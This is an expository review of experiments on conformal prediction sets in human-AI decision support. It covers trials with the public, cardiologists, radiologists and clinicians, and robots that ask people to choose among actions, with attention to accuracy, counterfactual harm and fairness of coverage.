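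Scores can also affect how people judge cases later, without the model. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 people who judged the probability that images showed blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. One group saw an overly cautious AI system's scores, another saw the same system's recalibrated scores and a third saw only its labels. Participants then made further judgments without help. The miscalibrated scores improved people's own calibration, so the most accurate scores may not always be best for training operators.

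Researchers can measure reliance on a single suggestion by recording whether people accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They have had less developed methods for sets, where someone can follow the advice and still choose the wrong label, or ignore it and happen to pick a label in the set. *A Framework for Measuring Appropriate Reliance on Set-Valued AI Advice* (Mishra and Schoeffer, 2026) proposes the first formal measures of reliance on sets, which require people to answer once before seeing the set and again afterwards. The three experiments with sets recorded only one answer per case, so they cannot show how often seeing a set led people to correct a mistake or abandon a correct answer.

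### The missing comparison with calibrated scores

None of these experiments compared prediction sets with scores that the researchers had recalibrated for the data people saw. Zhang and colleagues came closest, but they showed raw softmax scores, which they considered well calibrated for ordinary images and unreliable for corrupted ones. They left a comparison with recalibrated scores to future work, and no later trial with the public appears to have made that comparison.

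The results suggest that recalibration alone would not have fixed the scored displays for the hardest images. Temperature scaling does not change the order of the labels, so the top ten would still have contained the right one for only two of the ten images with the longest sets. However, lower scores might have led people to ignore the list and rely on their own judgment, which worked better for those images.

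A fair trial would use the same model and cases for every group, and the same labelled data to recalibrate the scores and set the threshold for the sets. One group would see the top label with its calibrated score, a second would see calibrated scores for several labels, a third would see the set alone, and a fourth would see the set with a score beside each label. Comparing the last two groups would show whether adding scores to a set helps people. With only four labels, as at the airfield, one group could see every score.

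The trial would need to be larger than most of those so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.4, the smallest gain of sets over lists that Cresswell and colleagues found, it would need about 100 people per group. For an effect half that size, it would need about 400 per group. The difference between sets and good scores could easily be that small, since both come from the same model.

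It should also penalize some mistakes more than others. The experiments with sets counted every wrong label as one error, so confusing two kinds of bird counted as much as missing a helicopter. A task with equal penalties cannot show whether people weigh scores against losses, or whether a set makes them notice a dangerous possibility. If participants instead chose between alerting and waiting, with the losses from the airfield example, researchers could measure how much each display reduced the average loss and how often people jammed a helicopter.

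## Experiments on how sets are built and whether people may choose outside them

In the trials with the public described so far, people could answer with any label, so they had to judge when to distrust a prediction set. One group of researchers proposes removing the need for that judgement by making the system accept only labels from the set.

### Requiring an answer from the set

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, argue that people gain from an aid they can overrule only if they know when it is wrong, and that nobody has found a reliable way to ensure this. If people must choose from the set, their accuracy depends only on how often the set omits the true label, which makes a mistake certain, and how hard it is to choose among the labels that remain. Raising the error rate α removes more labels, which makes the choice easier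 but means the true label is omitted more often.

Suppose an operator is right 76% of the time without help. If the prediction sets have 95% coverage, the operator must be right in 80% of the cases where the set contains the true label to match that accuracy, because 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

Straitouri and colleagues look for the α that gives the highest accuracy. With m calibration cases there are only m different thresholds, so a program can try them all if it can predict how a person would answer. They base this prediction on a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true label when working alone. They assume that removing some options leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Suppose an operator who sees a helicopter says helicopter 60% of the time, drone 20%, bird 15% and balloon 5%. The predicted accuracy for helicopters is then 0.60/0.80, or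 75%, with the set {drone, helicopter}, and 0.60/0.95, or 63%, with {drone, bird, helicopter}.

In simulations based on real people's unaided answers, the restricted sets cut the person's mistakes by about 80% and led to over 72% fewer mistakes than the classifier made alone. But nobody in these tests chose from a set, so the figures depend on how accurately the simulation models a person's choices. Using the calibration cases to choose α breaks the ordinary coverage guarantee, which requires α to be independent of them. A designer who tunes α this way should measure coverage on fresh cases before displaying a coverage figure.

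*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the restricted design to several people, favouring those who would tend to pick a label from the set even without seeing it.

### A test with 2,751 people

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, replaced the simulated experts with 2,751 people recruited online, who gave 194,407 answers. The participants sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bottle, clock, bear and truck. The classifier was right 84.8% of the time and people working alone 76.0%.

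In the strict version, each question listed only the labels in the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option, which let people pick a label outside the set. In both versions, people could choose any label if the set was empty. The researchers collected answers for every set that any threshold could produce, so they could calculate accuracy at each error rate without a model of the person.

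Most designers could not collect so many answers, so the study also tested a faster way to find the best error rate, which infers several results from each answer. Suppose the object is a helicopter and the operator picks "helicopter" from {drone, bird, helicopter}. The method assumes that the operator would also have picked it from any shorter set that contained it. Any set without it would have made the operator wrong. One answer therefore gives the result for all stricter thresholds, which produce shorter sets. If the operator picks "drone" instead, the method assumes that longer sets would also have led to a mistake.

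The method always tests the middle one of the thresholds still in question, so each answer settles at least half of them. With the study's 120 calibration images, about seven answers give a result for every threshold. The method repeats this with new images and drops any threshold that is clearly worse than another.

Nobody can check the assumption directly, because a person cannot answer the same image afresh with two different sets, but the researchers could check it on average. Except on easy images, people were more accurate with smaller sets that contained the true label. Even when the researchers scrambled answers on all the images to violate the assumption, the chosen error rate gave an accuracy only 3.8% below the best possible. The search also found a better error rate than the earlier method based on simulated experts did.

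People were more accurate when they had to choose from the prediction set than when they could choose outside it, at every error rate low enough to be useful. At very high error rates the difference disappeared, because most sets were empty and people could then choose freely under either rule.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by comparing answers in the lenient version. People found the right label outside a set that lacked it less often than they answered wrongly when the set contained it. This explanation is incomplete because some of those wrong answers came from inside the set, so the strict version would not have prevented them. A more relevant comparison would count only the wrong answers chosen from outside sets that contained the right label. The difference in accuracy suggests that these were more common than right answers from outside the set.

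The participants saw the same noisy photographs that the classifier was given, so they rarely had a good reason to choose a label outside the set. An operator who can hear an engine or check a flight schedule has better reasons to do so, and might gain more from being allowed to than these participants did.

### When the restriction makes a right answer wrong

Under the strict version, the operator is wrong whenever the set omits the correct label, even for objects they would have identified without help. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call it counterfactual harm when a person who would have been right alone is wrong with the system, and they measure it as the share of all cases in which this happens.

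Under the same assumption about shorter sets, harm occurs only when the person would have been right alone and the set omits the true label. A designer can therefore estimate the harm rate from unaided answers before anyone uses the system. Suppose an operator working alone would identify 760 of 1,000 objects correctly. The sets omit the true label for 50 objects, 30 of which the operator would have identified alone, so the harm rate is 3%. For the restriction to improve accuracy, the sets must prevent more than 30 of the operator's own mistakes. They could prevent at most 220, because the operator would be wrong alone on 240 objects and the sets omit the true label for 20 of those.

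If the assumption holds only on average, a set that contains the true label may still lead some people from a right answer to a wrong one. On objects whose true label is in the set, these losses cannot outnumber the gains, and the gains cannot exceed 220. The harm rate in the example is therefore between 3% and 25%. Straitouri and colleagues found that this range was often wide in practice.

They also provide a way to limit harm. The designer collects unaided answers on n calibration cases and finds the threshold with the shortest sets for which

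(number of harmed cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, this allows nine harmed cases.

The experiments tested harm limits of 1% and 5% on the noisy photographs, using five classifiers with accuracies from 69% to 85%. Every system that restricted people's choice of labels caused some harm. Showing all 16 labels avoided harm but left people at their unaided accuracy of 77.1%. The most accurate systems exceeded the 1% limit.

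In a simulation in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024), which used the same photographs and the best of those classifiers, the most accurate conformal sets raised accuracy to 91.9%. A designer can therefore have 77.1% accuracy with no harm, or about 92% if harm to more than one case in 100 is acceptable. Both accuracies come from simulated people. Real participants' accuracy differed, but the trade-off was similar.

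The harm rate counts all mistakes equally, which is a serious limitation at an airfield. If an operator hears rotor blades but the screen shows only {drone, bird}, the strict version prevents them from choosing "helicopter" and could lead to a helicopter being jammed. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues compare their design to aircraft systems that restrict pilots in normal operation, and accept that experts should be able to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances.

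If the operator must be able to overrule the aid, a reasonable compromise would be to restrict the choice to the set by default but let the operator leave it by taking an extra step, such as giving a reason. The lenient version in the large study made leaving the set easy, so its lower accuracy does not show how an override that requires an extra step would perform. A very low error rate for helicopters would also reduce how often the operator needed to leave the set.

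### Why the smallest set is not always the most useful

The benefit of a small prediction set depends on who uses it, although researchers usually prefer the method with the smallest sets at a given coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two idealised users: one who can verify every label and always finds the true one if it is in the set, and one who picks a label from the set at random. Suppose one system has 90% coverage with two labels per set, and another has 96% coverage with four. The verifier would be right 90% of the time with the first system and 96% with the second, while the guesser would be right 45% and 24% of the time.

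Most people fall between these extremes, and for them it also matters which labels the set contains. De Toni and colleagues give an example with three labels, say drone, bird and helicopter, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The person guesses at random if the object is a drone. If it is a bird or a helicopter, the person is right 60% of the time and otherwise says "drone".

A conformal method that ranks labels by probability can offer only {drone}, {drone, bird}, {drone, bird, helicopter} or an empty set. The person is right 40% of the time with the first set, 41% with the second and 49% with the third. The most useful set is {bird, helicopter}, even though it leaves out drone, the most likely label. The person always tells a bird from a helicopter, so accuracy with that set is 60%.

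This set also shows the danger of maximising only accuracy. It makes the person wrong about every drone, including the third of drones they would have identified without it. The harm rate is therefore 13%, and an operator whose job is to detect drones could not use the set.

De Toni and colleagues proved that finding the most accurate set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case as the number of labels grows. With four labels, a program can check all 15 non-empty sets. For longer lists, they propose a greedy method. It takes the model's top k labels, starts from an empty set and keeps adding whichever label gives the highest predicted accuracy. It repeats this for every k and keeps the best set it finds. The predicted accuracy is calculated from the model's scores and the person's confusion matrix. The greedy set's predicted accuracy is always at least as high as that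 of a conformal set built by ranking labels by score.

The table shows the simulated accuracy on the noisy photographs. The conformal column gives the accuracy for the best of four nonconformity scores, each with its best error rate.

| Noise level | Person alone | Classifier alone | Conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
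| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The greedy method's improvements over conformal sets were small, and at the two middle noise levels they were smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The method helped more when the person was much weaker than the classifier. In one synthetic task, the classifier was right 70% of the time and the person 38%. Accuracy rose to 73.4% with the best conformal sets and 78.2% with the greedy ones.

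Greedy sets were larger overall than conformal sets, but in the synthetic task the researchers examined in detail, greedy sets were two to three times less likely to contain both the true label and the label the person most often confused with it. An operator may find it easier to choose among four very different objects than between two similar ones.

The simulated people followed exactly the model that the greedy method used to build the sets, which favours the method. Real people may respond differently. Greedy sets also have no coverage guarantee, so a designer could not promise operators that the sets contain the true label 90% of the time.

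### Deciding when to show a set

A set can also do more harm than good if the operator would have been right without it. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of showing information as the person's chance of a mistake without it minus their chance with it. If an operator's error rate on blurred objects falls from 40% to 25% when a set appears, the value is 15 percentage points. If it rises from 5% to 7% on clear objects, the value is −2 points and the system should hide the set. Under a limited budget, the best policy is to show information where its value is positive and highest.

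Learning the values requires answers from people who saw the information and from people who did not. In recorded answers to the noisy photographs, accuracy was about 77% without sets. It was 85% when every image had a set at α = 0.05, about the same as the classifier alone. Showing sets only where the policy predicted a benefit raised accuracy slightly, to 86%.

Withholding advice helped more clearly in a task where people judged whether emails were fraudulent. The advice was a single label from a model, and showing it every time lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%. The learned policy reached about 81% with a budget of 30%. A simpler policy, which showed advice when the classifier was uncertain, never did better than showing none, so advice does not necessarily help people with cases that are hard for the classifier.

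Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 people, who each classified 20 items. In one group the policy decided when to show advice, and in the other people requested it themselves. Both groups could get advice on at most 6 or 14 items. On photographs, accuracy was 80% when the policy chose and 77% when people chose, a statistically significant difference. On emails, accuracy was 82% and 83%, a difference that could be due to chance.

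On emails, people followed advice they had requested 96% of the time but unrequested advice only 85% of the time. The researchers suggest this may explain why the policy did not help. If the policy group had always followed the email advice, their accuracy would have been 85%. An automatic display may appear at the right times and still lose some of its benefit because the operator did not ask for it.

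### Several rounds of exchange

An operator may also want to propose some labels, see the system's response and then reconsider. In *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) let the user set two limits on the system's mistakes in such an exchange. One limits how often the system drops the true label when the person has already proposed it, an error they call counterfactual harm. The other limits how often the system fails to add the true label when the person has missed it.

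The system uses one threshold for labels the person has proposed and another for the rest. After each problem, it receives the true answer and adjusts both thresholds, much as adaptive conformal inference does. With a step size of 0.05, neither error rate can exceed its limit by more than 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 problems, however people behave.

Noorani and colleagues asked 50 people to count shapes in cluttered images. Participants saw each image for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. They then saw a set from an AI model that had analysed a noisy version of the image, looked at the image again for half a second and revised their guess. The model updated its set, and the participant gave a final range. Each participant did this 20 times with one of three versions of the system.

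In the version with limits of 5% for harm and 50% for failing to add the true answer, people whose initial range included the right number dropped it 5.1% of the time if the system kept it and 35.3% of the time if the system left it out. In a version with a 30% limit for harm, people who had missed the right number found it 35.8% of the time if the system's set contained it and 6.4% of the time if it did not.

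These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of the sets, because the images the system failed on could have been harder for people too. The comparison between versions of the system is stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to versions. People abandoned right answers more often when the system had a looser limit on harm.

Participants in this study were free to ignore the system's set, yet many abandoned a correct answer when the set omitted it. Allowing operators to overrule the aid therefore does not remove counterfactual harm unless they also stick to their own judgement when the set contradicts it.

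### A trial of equal coverage for different groups

Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups of cases. Calibrating each group separately gives them all the same coverage, which many researchers have treated as the standard of fairness. A 2025 trial by Cresswell and colleagues tested whether equal coverage also gives people similar help with every group.

Researchers recruited 600 people for three tasks. In the first, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. The photographs were divided into four groups by the person's apparent age, including "unknown". In the second, participants read a short biography and chose among ten occupations, with the biographies grouped by the subject's gender. In the third, they identified which of eight emotions a voice recording expressed, with the recordings grouped by the actor's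 gender.

For each task, 50 people worked without aid, 50 saw ordinary sets with marginal coverage, and 50 saw sets with equal coverage for each group. Another 50 saw average-k sets, which use a single cut-off on the softmax score to reach a certain average size. All the sets aimed for 90% coverage. Participants practised on 20 examples and then answered 50 questions. They could choose any label and saw the correct answer after each response.

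The next table gives the largest differences between groups in coverage and average set size.

| Task | Coverage gap, ordinary sets | Coverage gap, equal coverage | Size gap, ordinary sets | Size gap, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 points | 2.6 points | 0.75 labels | 3.16 labels |
| Biographies | 2.7 points | 0.0 points | 0.03 labels | 0.43 labels |
| Recordings | 3.9 points | 0.6 points | 0.07 labels | 0.71 labels |

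The researchers measured the benefit of sets with odds ratios. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 60% accuracy means odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.4 compared with no aid would raise those odds to 2.1, or about 68% accuracy. Dividing the highest group's odds ratio in a task by the lowest group's shows how unequal the benefits were, and a result of 1 means that all groups gained equally.

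| Task and group | Ordinary sets | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs, middle | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs, older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs, unknown age | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| *Highest divided by lowest* | *1.26* | *1.51* |
| Biographies, female | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies, male | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| *Highest divided by lowest* | *1.12* | *1.33* |
| Recordings, female | 1.34 | 1.43 |
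| Recordings, male | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| *Highest divided by lowest* | *1.01* | *1.28* |

Equal coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. For photographs of older people and people of unknown age, participants did slightly worse with equal-coverage sets than with no aid.

Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. Equalizing coverage lengthens the hard group's sets and shortens the easy group's. People benefit most from short sets, so the change helps them with the group they already found easier. For the hard group, the extra coverage may not make up for the longer sets. Suppose that among 1,000 hard objects, coverage rises from 80% to 90%, but the longer sets reduce people's accuracy from 75% to 65% when the set contains the true label. If nobody finds the right label outside the set, correct answers fall from 600 to 585.

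Across the nine combinations of task and method, the benefit varied with set size and the share of singletons, but not with coverage or how often people chose from the set.

The estimates for individual groups are uncertain. Older people appeared in about 6% of the test photographs, or roughly three of the 50 that each participant saw. The two odds ratios of 0.91 were not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that the sets did harm. Random variation alone would also make the benefits look unequal, because the highest ratio divided by the lowest is always at least 1.

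Cresswell and colleagues rely on the results going in the same direction in all three tasks, as they had predicted before collecting the data. If equal coverage made no difference, this would still happen by chance one time in eight. The trial is therefore good reason to doubt that equal coverage ensures equal benefits, but weaker evidence that it generally makes them less equal.

As an alternative, the researchers recommend giving each group sets of the same average size, or the same number of singletons. They did not build such sets for the trial, and the average-k results raise doubts about the idea because differences in average size cannot fully explain the unequal benefits. On biographies, average-k sets had a size gap of only 0.01 labels, yet the highest odds ratio divided by the lowest was 1.34, about the same as with equal coverage. On photographs, average-k sets had a larger size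 gap than ordinary sets (1.10 labels compared with 0.75) but more equal benefits (a ratio of 1.11 compared with 1.26).

Making set sizes equal can also reduce coverage. Suppose ordinary sets at the airfield average 1.5 labels by day, with 95% coverage, and two labels at night, with 70% coverage. To match the daytime length, the designer would have to remove labels from the night sets, and coverage at night would fall below 70%. If the missing label is sometimes "helicopter", a small gain in average accuracy at night may not be worth the extra misses. Lengthening the daytime sets to two labels instead would not help the night operator. A better night camera could make the night sets shorter without lowering their coverage.

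## Studies with clinicians, robot operators and military personnel

Cresswell and colleagues found that members of the public were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists, but the tasks needed no training. Trained people such as cardiologists or soldiers might gain less from sets, because they may already think of the alternatives, or more, because they can reject a wrong label that a layperson would accept.

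Few researchers have tested conformal prediction sets with clinicians, robot operators or military personnel. In April 2021, Vazquez and Facelli searched for papers on clinical uses of conformal prediction, excluding work on medical images, and found 14 (*Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, 2022). Most of these studies had no input from practising clinicians. For example, Papadopoulos and co-workers used the records of 6,387 patients to predict which of nine conditions was causing severe abdominal pain, but did not report testing whether the output was useful in a hospital.

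### How clinicians would use a set

For *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021), Lu, Lemay and colleagues interviewed four clinicians in a large hospital system: a neuroradiologist, a radiologist, a neurologist and a clinical fellow. The interviews suggested two uses for prediction sets, which the researchers call ruling out and ruling in.

Prediction sets could help doctors rule out a diagnosis in stroke care. Doctors usually treat a stroke caused by a clot with a drug that dissolves the clot, but the same drug would make a bleed in the brain worse, so they first order a CT scan to rule out bleeding. If the prediction set for the scan leaves out "bleeding", the doctor has a reason to give the drug. In emergency departments, a set could help doctors rule conditions in by listing the critical ones a patient may have. Some conditions are of little concern alone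 but dangerous together, so a list could be more useful than a single diagnosis.

Doctors can safely use the sets to rule out a bleed only if bleeds have their own threshold, as with helicopters at the airfield. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the coverage target for bleeds is 99%, so the sets miss about one. The reliability of a set without "bleeding" also depends on the other 900 scans. If the sets leave out "bleeding" for 600 of those scans, about one exclusion in 600 is wrong, but if they leave it out for only 50, about one in 51 is wrong, even though the coverage for bleeds is the same.

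The neuroradiologist said that the right sensitivity depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. A routine check that everything looks normal needs a different threshold from a search for one suspected condition, so the same image might need a different error rate for each purpose.

The radiologist disliked percentages ("Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%") and preferred categories such as "highly confident" and "uncertain". Two other interviewees suggested hiding low-confidence predictions altogether on some displays. Lu and colleagues argue that prediction sets suit clinicians because doctors already express uncertainty through a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. But a single diagnosis marked "uncertain" would also meet the radiologist's objection. Although four interviews can suggest uses for sets, they cannot show whether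 sets lead to better diagnoses.

### A trial with 62 cardiologists

*Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. In the study, 62 cardiologists interpreted electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group received a single suggested diagnosis and the other a set of possible diagnoses. The cardiologists given sets were significantly more accurate, particularly on complex cases, where the effect size was 0.53. For cardiologists with less than ten years' experience, the effect size was 0.67.

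If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect size of 0.53 means that the average cardiologist with prediction sets did better than about 70% of those with single diagnoses. The estimate is imprecise. With 31 people in each group and an effect size measured between people, the 95% range would run from about 0.03 to 1.03. The estimate for less experienced cardiologists is probably even less certain because it comes from a smaller group.

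The trial used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which researchers stage the advice and present it to participants as a system's output. This let Folgado and colleagues control what each cardiologist saw, but they therefore tested a way of presenting advice more than conformal prediction itself. A working system would sometimes leave out the right diagnosis, at a rate that depends on its calibration data. If the staged sets were better than a real system's, the trial overstates the benefit.

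Written explanations specific to each case also improved accuracy, with an effect size of 0.62, about as large as the effect of the sets on complex cases. A hospital that adopted sets without explanations might therefore get only part of the benefit. The trial is good evidence that specialists can use alternative diagnoses well. It does not show that they would do better with a set than with calibrated scores for several diagnoses, because it compared sets with a single suggestion.

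### Comparing sets with the labels of several experts

A clinician might interpret a set with two labels as two diagnoses that a colleague could reasonably make. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, using Pap smears (cell samples used to screen for cervical cancer) from a hospital in rural Kenya. Four experts labelled each of 438 image tiles, using the classes normal, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion and artefact. The researchers compared these labels with the conformal sets.

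The experts often disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers measured coverage against the majority label. The table gives the results for one of their three models with a 95% coverage target.

| Method | Coverage | Average set size | Labels in the set that an expert gave | Experts' labels that the set contains | Exact match |
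|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 92% | 1.69 | 80% | 70% | 34% |
| APS | 96% | 2.08 | 72% | 76% | 29% |
| RAPS | 98% | 2.21 | 69% | 78% | 27% |

The sets usually contained the majority label but matched the experts' full list of labels only about a third of the time. On average, 28% of the labels in an APS set were ones none of the four experts had chosen. Hagos and colleagues warn that users may see the right label in a set and assume the others are meaningful too.

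This criticism is partly unfair because conformal prediction's guarantee covers only a single true label, not the other labels in the set. Four experts are also too few to show every reasonable label. If one expert in ten would call a tile a low-grade lesion, there is only a 34% chance that at least one of four would do so. In the other 66% of cases, a set that included the label would appear to contain an error. Even so, a doctor should not assume that a colleague would defend every label in a set as a diagnosis.

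The length of a set was a better guide to disagreement among the experts than the labels in it. The researchers report that length matched the number of different labels the experts gave on 58% to 93% of tiles, depending on the model and method. But length did not reliably indicate unfamiliar images. On images of bone marrow, which the models had never seen, the sets grew longer with only one of the three models.

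The plain score also missed its 90% coverage target with all three models, reaching 81% to 86%. The test tiles came from only 25 slides, and 9% of the test tiles showed high-grade lesions, compared with 4% of the calibration tiles. Either fact could explain the shortfall. The study compared the sets with expert judgement, but no clinician used them to make a decision, so it did not measure their effect on that judgement.

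### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

When its confidence is low, a system can hide its prediction instead of showing a long set. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient may have any combination of them.

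Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The model gave a separate score for each cause. The researchers picked out 28 predictions, of which only about 10% were right. One group saw these predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. Both groups saw the remaining predictions, which were 91% accurate. The table covers only the 28 poor predictions.

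| Measure | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Wrongly diagnosed when absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the predictions brought accuracy almost back to the level without AI, but clinicians missed more conditions and wrongly diagnosed fewer. At these rates, they would miss seven more of every 100 conditions that are present and wrongly diagnose six fewer of every 100 that are absent. Despite the similar accuracy, patients may be worse off if a missed condition does more harm than an unnecessary treatment.

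The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. Both increases are relative to the cases without AI, which always came first, so practice or fatigue may have contributed. In the randomised comparison, the groups with shown and hidden predictions missed nearly the same share of diagnoses. This comparison therefore supports hiding bad predictions more clearly than it shows that hiding them causes missed diagnoses.

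Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that they understood it. Clinicians may also have focused on the conditions for which they could see a prediction. A prediction set that leaves out a condition gives the clinician even more reason to stop thinking about it, which does harm if the set is wrong. When the model cannot decide, a set such as {pneumonia, no pneumonia} would at least keep the condition on the screen. Nobody appears to have compared such a set with a message that the model defers.

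The design also favoured hiding, because the researchers knew the right answers when they chose which predictions to hide. A real system would have to guess which predictions were unreliable, so it would hide more good ones and show more bad ones.

Clinicians with less training depended more on the model. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 6 among physicians. Folgado and colleagues found that less experienced cardiologists gained more from staged sets. Wrong sets may therefore do the most harm to the people who benefit most from good advice.

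### A list of five diagnoses from a language model

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of diagnoses that looks like a prediction set but has no coverage guarantee. The researchers asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little explanation, five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

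| Format | Model's accuracy | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no aid |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The list of five diagnoses seems to have made radiologists less critical. When the first diagnosis listed was wrong, they gave that diagnosis 63% of the time if the explanation was right and 80% of the time if the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis followed it only 25% to 31% of the time.

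The advice differed in quality as well as form, so these results may not conflict with the gains that cardiologists made with sets. The first diagnosis on the list was right less often than the single diagnosis, so radiologists given the list had worse advice to follow. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all formats were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The figures for wrong advice also come from few patients, since the first diagnosis on the list was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases.

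The list always had five entries, so the trial is better evidence against fixed lists than against conformal sets. However, Spitzer and colleagues offer an explanation that could apply to both. A list of named options may look complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses not on it. They cite research suggesting that this effect grows with the number of options. The list left out the right diagnosis for four patients in 20, and the radiologists were not told how often to expect this.

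### Robots that ask a person to choose

A robot can use the size of a prediction set to decide when to involve a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents such a system, called KnowNo, for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. KnowNo handles this in four steps.

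1. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a probability, as if it were answering a multiple-choice question.
3. The system keeps every option above a threshold that it has calibrated on earlier examples.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

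When the prediction set includes one action for a plastic bowl and another for a metal bowl, the robot asks the person which bowl they mean. If people always choose the right action when the set includes it, the plan fails only when the set omits it. The coverage guarantee for the sets is then also a guarantee on the plan's success rate.

A task with several steps needs higher coverage at each step. If the prediction set at each of five steps had an independent 90% chance of including the right action, all five sets would include it only 59% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each one by the step at which the right action had the lowest probability. If the right action passes the threshold at that step, it passes at every other step too.

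The researchers tested the method on two real robots. One sorted toy food on a table over several steps, and the other handled objects in an office kitchen in a single step. The comparison method added up the model's raw probabilities until they reached a chosen total. The researchers tuned that total so that both methods produced correct plans at about the same rate.

| Test and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average set size | Help requests |
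|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| Table, summed probabilities | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| Table, no help | 41% | 38% | – | None |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, summed probabilities | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | – | None |

Conformal sets reduced requests for help by 14 percentage points in both tests, but the robots still depended heavily on people. In the tabletop test, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials, even though the designers accepted a failure rate of 25%.

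In the kitchen test, the plans met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out, so it does not apply if the arm drops a bowl. An operator who read the 85% as the chance that the robot would finish a task would be too optimistic.

The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly, which the experiments did not test. For the table task, the researchers simulated a person with fixed food preferences. If real people answered one request in ten wrongly, the rate of correct plans in the kitchen could fall by up to about seven percentage points. People who receive requests all day might also start to answer carelessly.

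When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, the sets still reached their coverage target, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of kitchen tasks instead of 67%. The weaker model was biased toward the last options on the list, so the method needed longer sets to reach the target. Coverage is therefore a poor guide to how much work a system leaves for its operator.

Later methods try to reduce these requests for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) observes that poor scores lead to overly large sets, which make robots ask too often. Its method first has the model list what the person might have meant and give each possibility a probability. This improved the calibration of the model's scores and lowered the rate of help requests while coverage stayed high. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction, and also scores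 each task by its worst step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists other successors, including one that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult ones. That distinction matters because a person can easily clarify an ambiguous instruction but may not know the answer to a difficult question.

*Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) applied conformal prediction sets to robots that identify rooms from a description. Without help, the model was right about 12% of the time. When it had to write its own list of plausible rooms, it asked for help in 15% of cases and success rose to about 19%. When it had to state whether it was certain, it asked for help every time, and success was 100% because the test treated people's answers as always correct. Conformal sets let the designer choose a balance between success and help requests that falls between these extremes.

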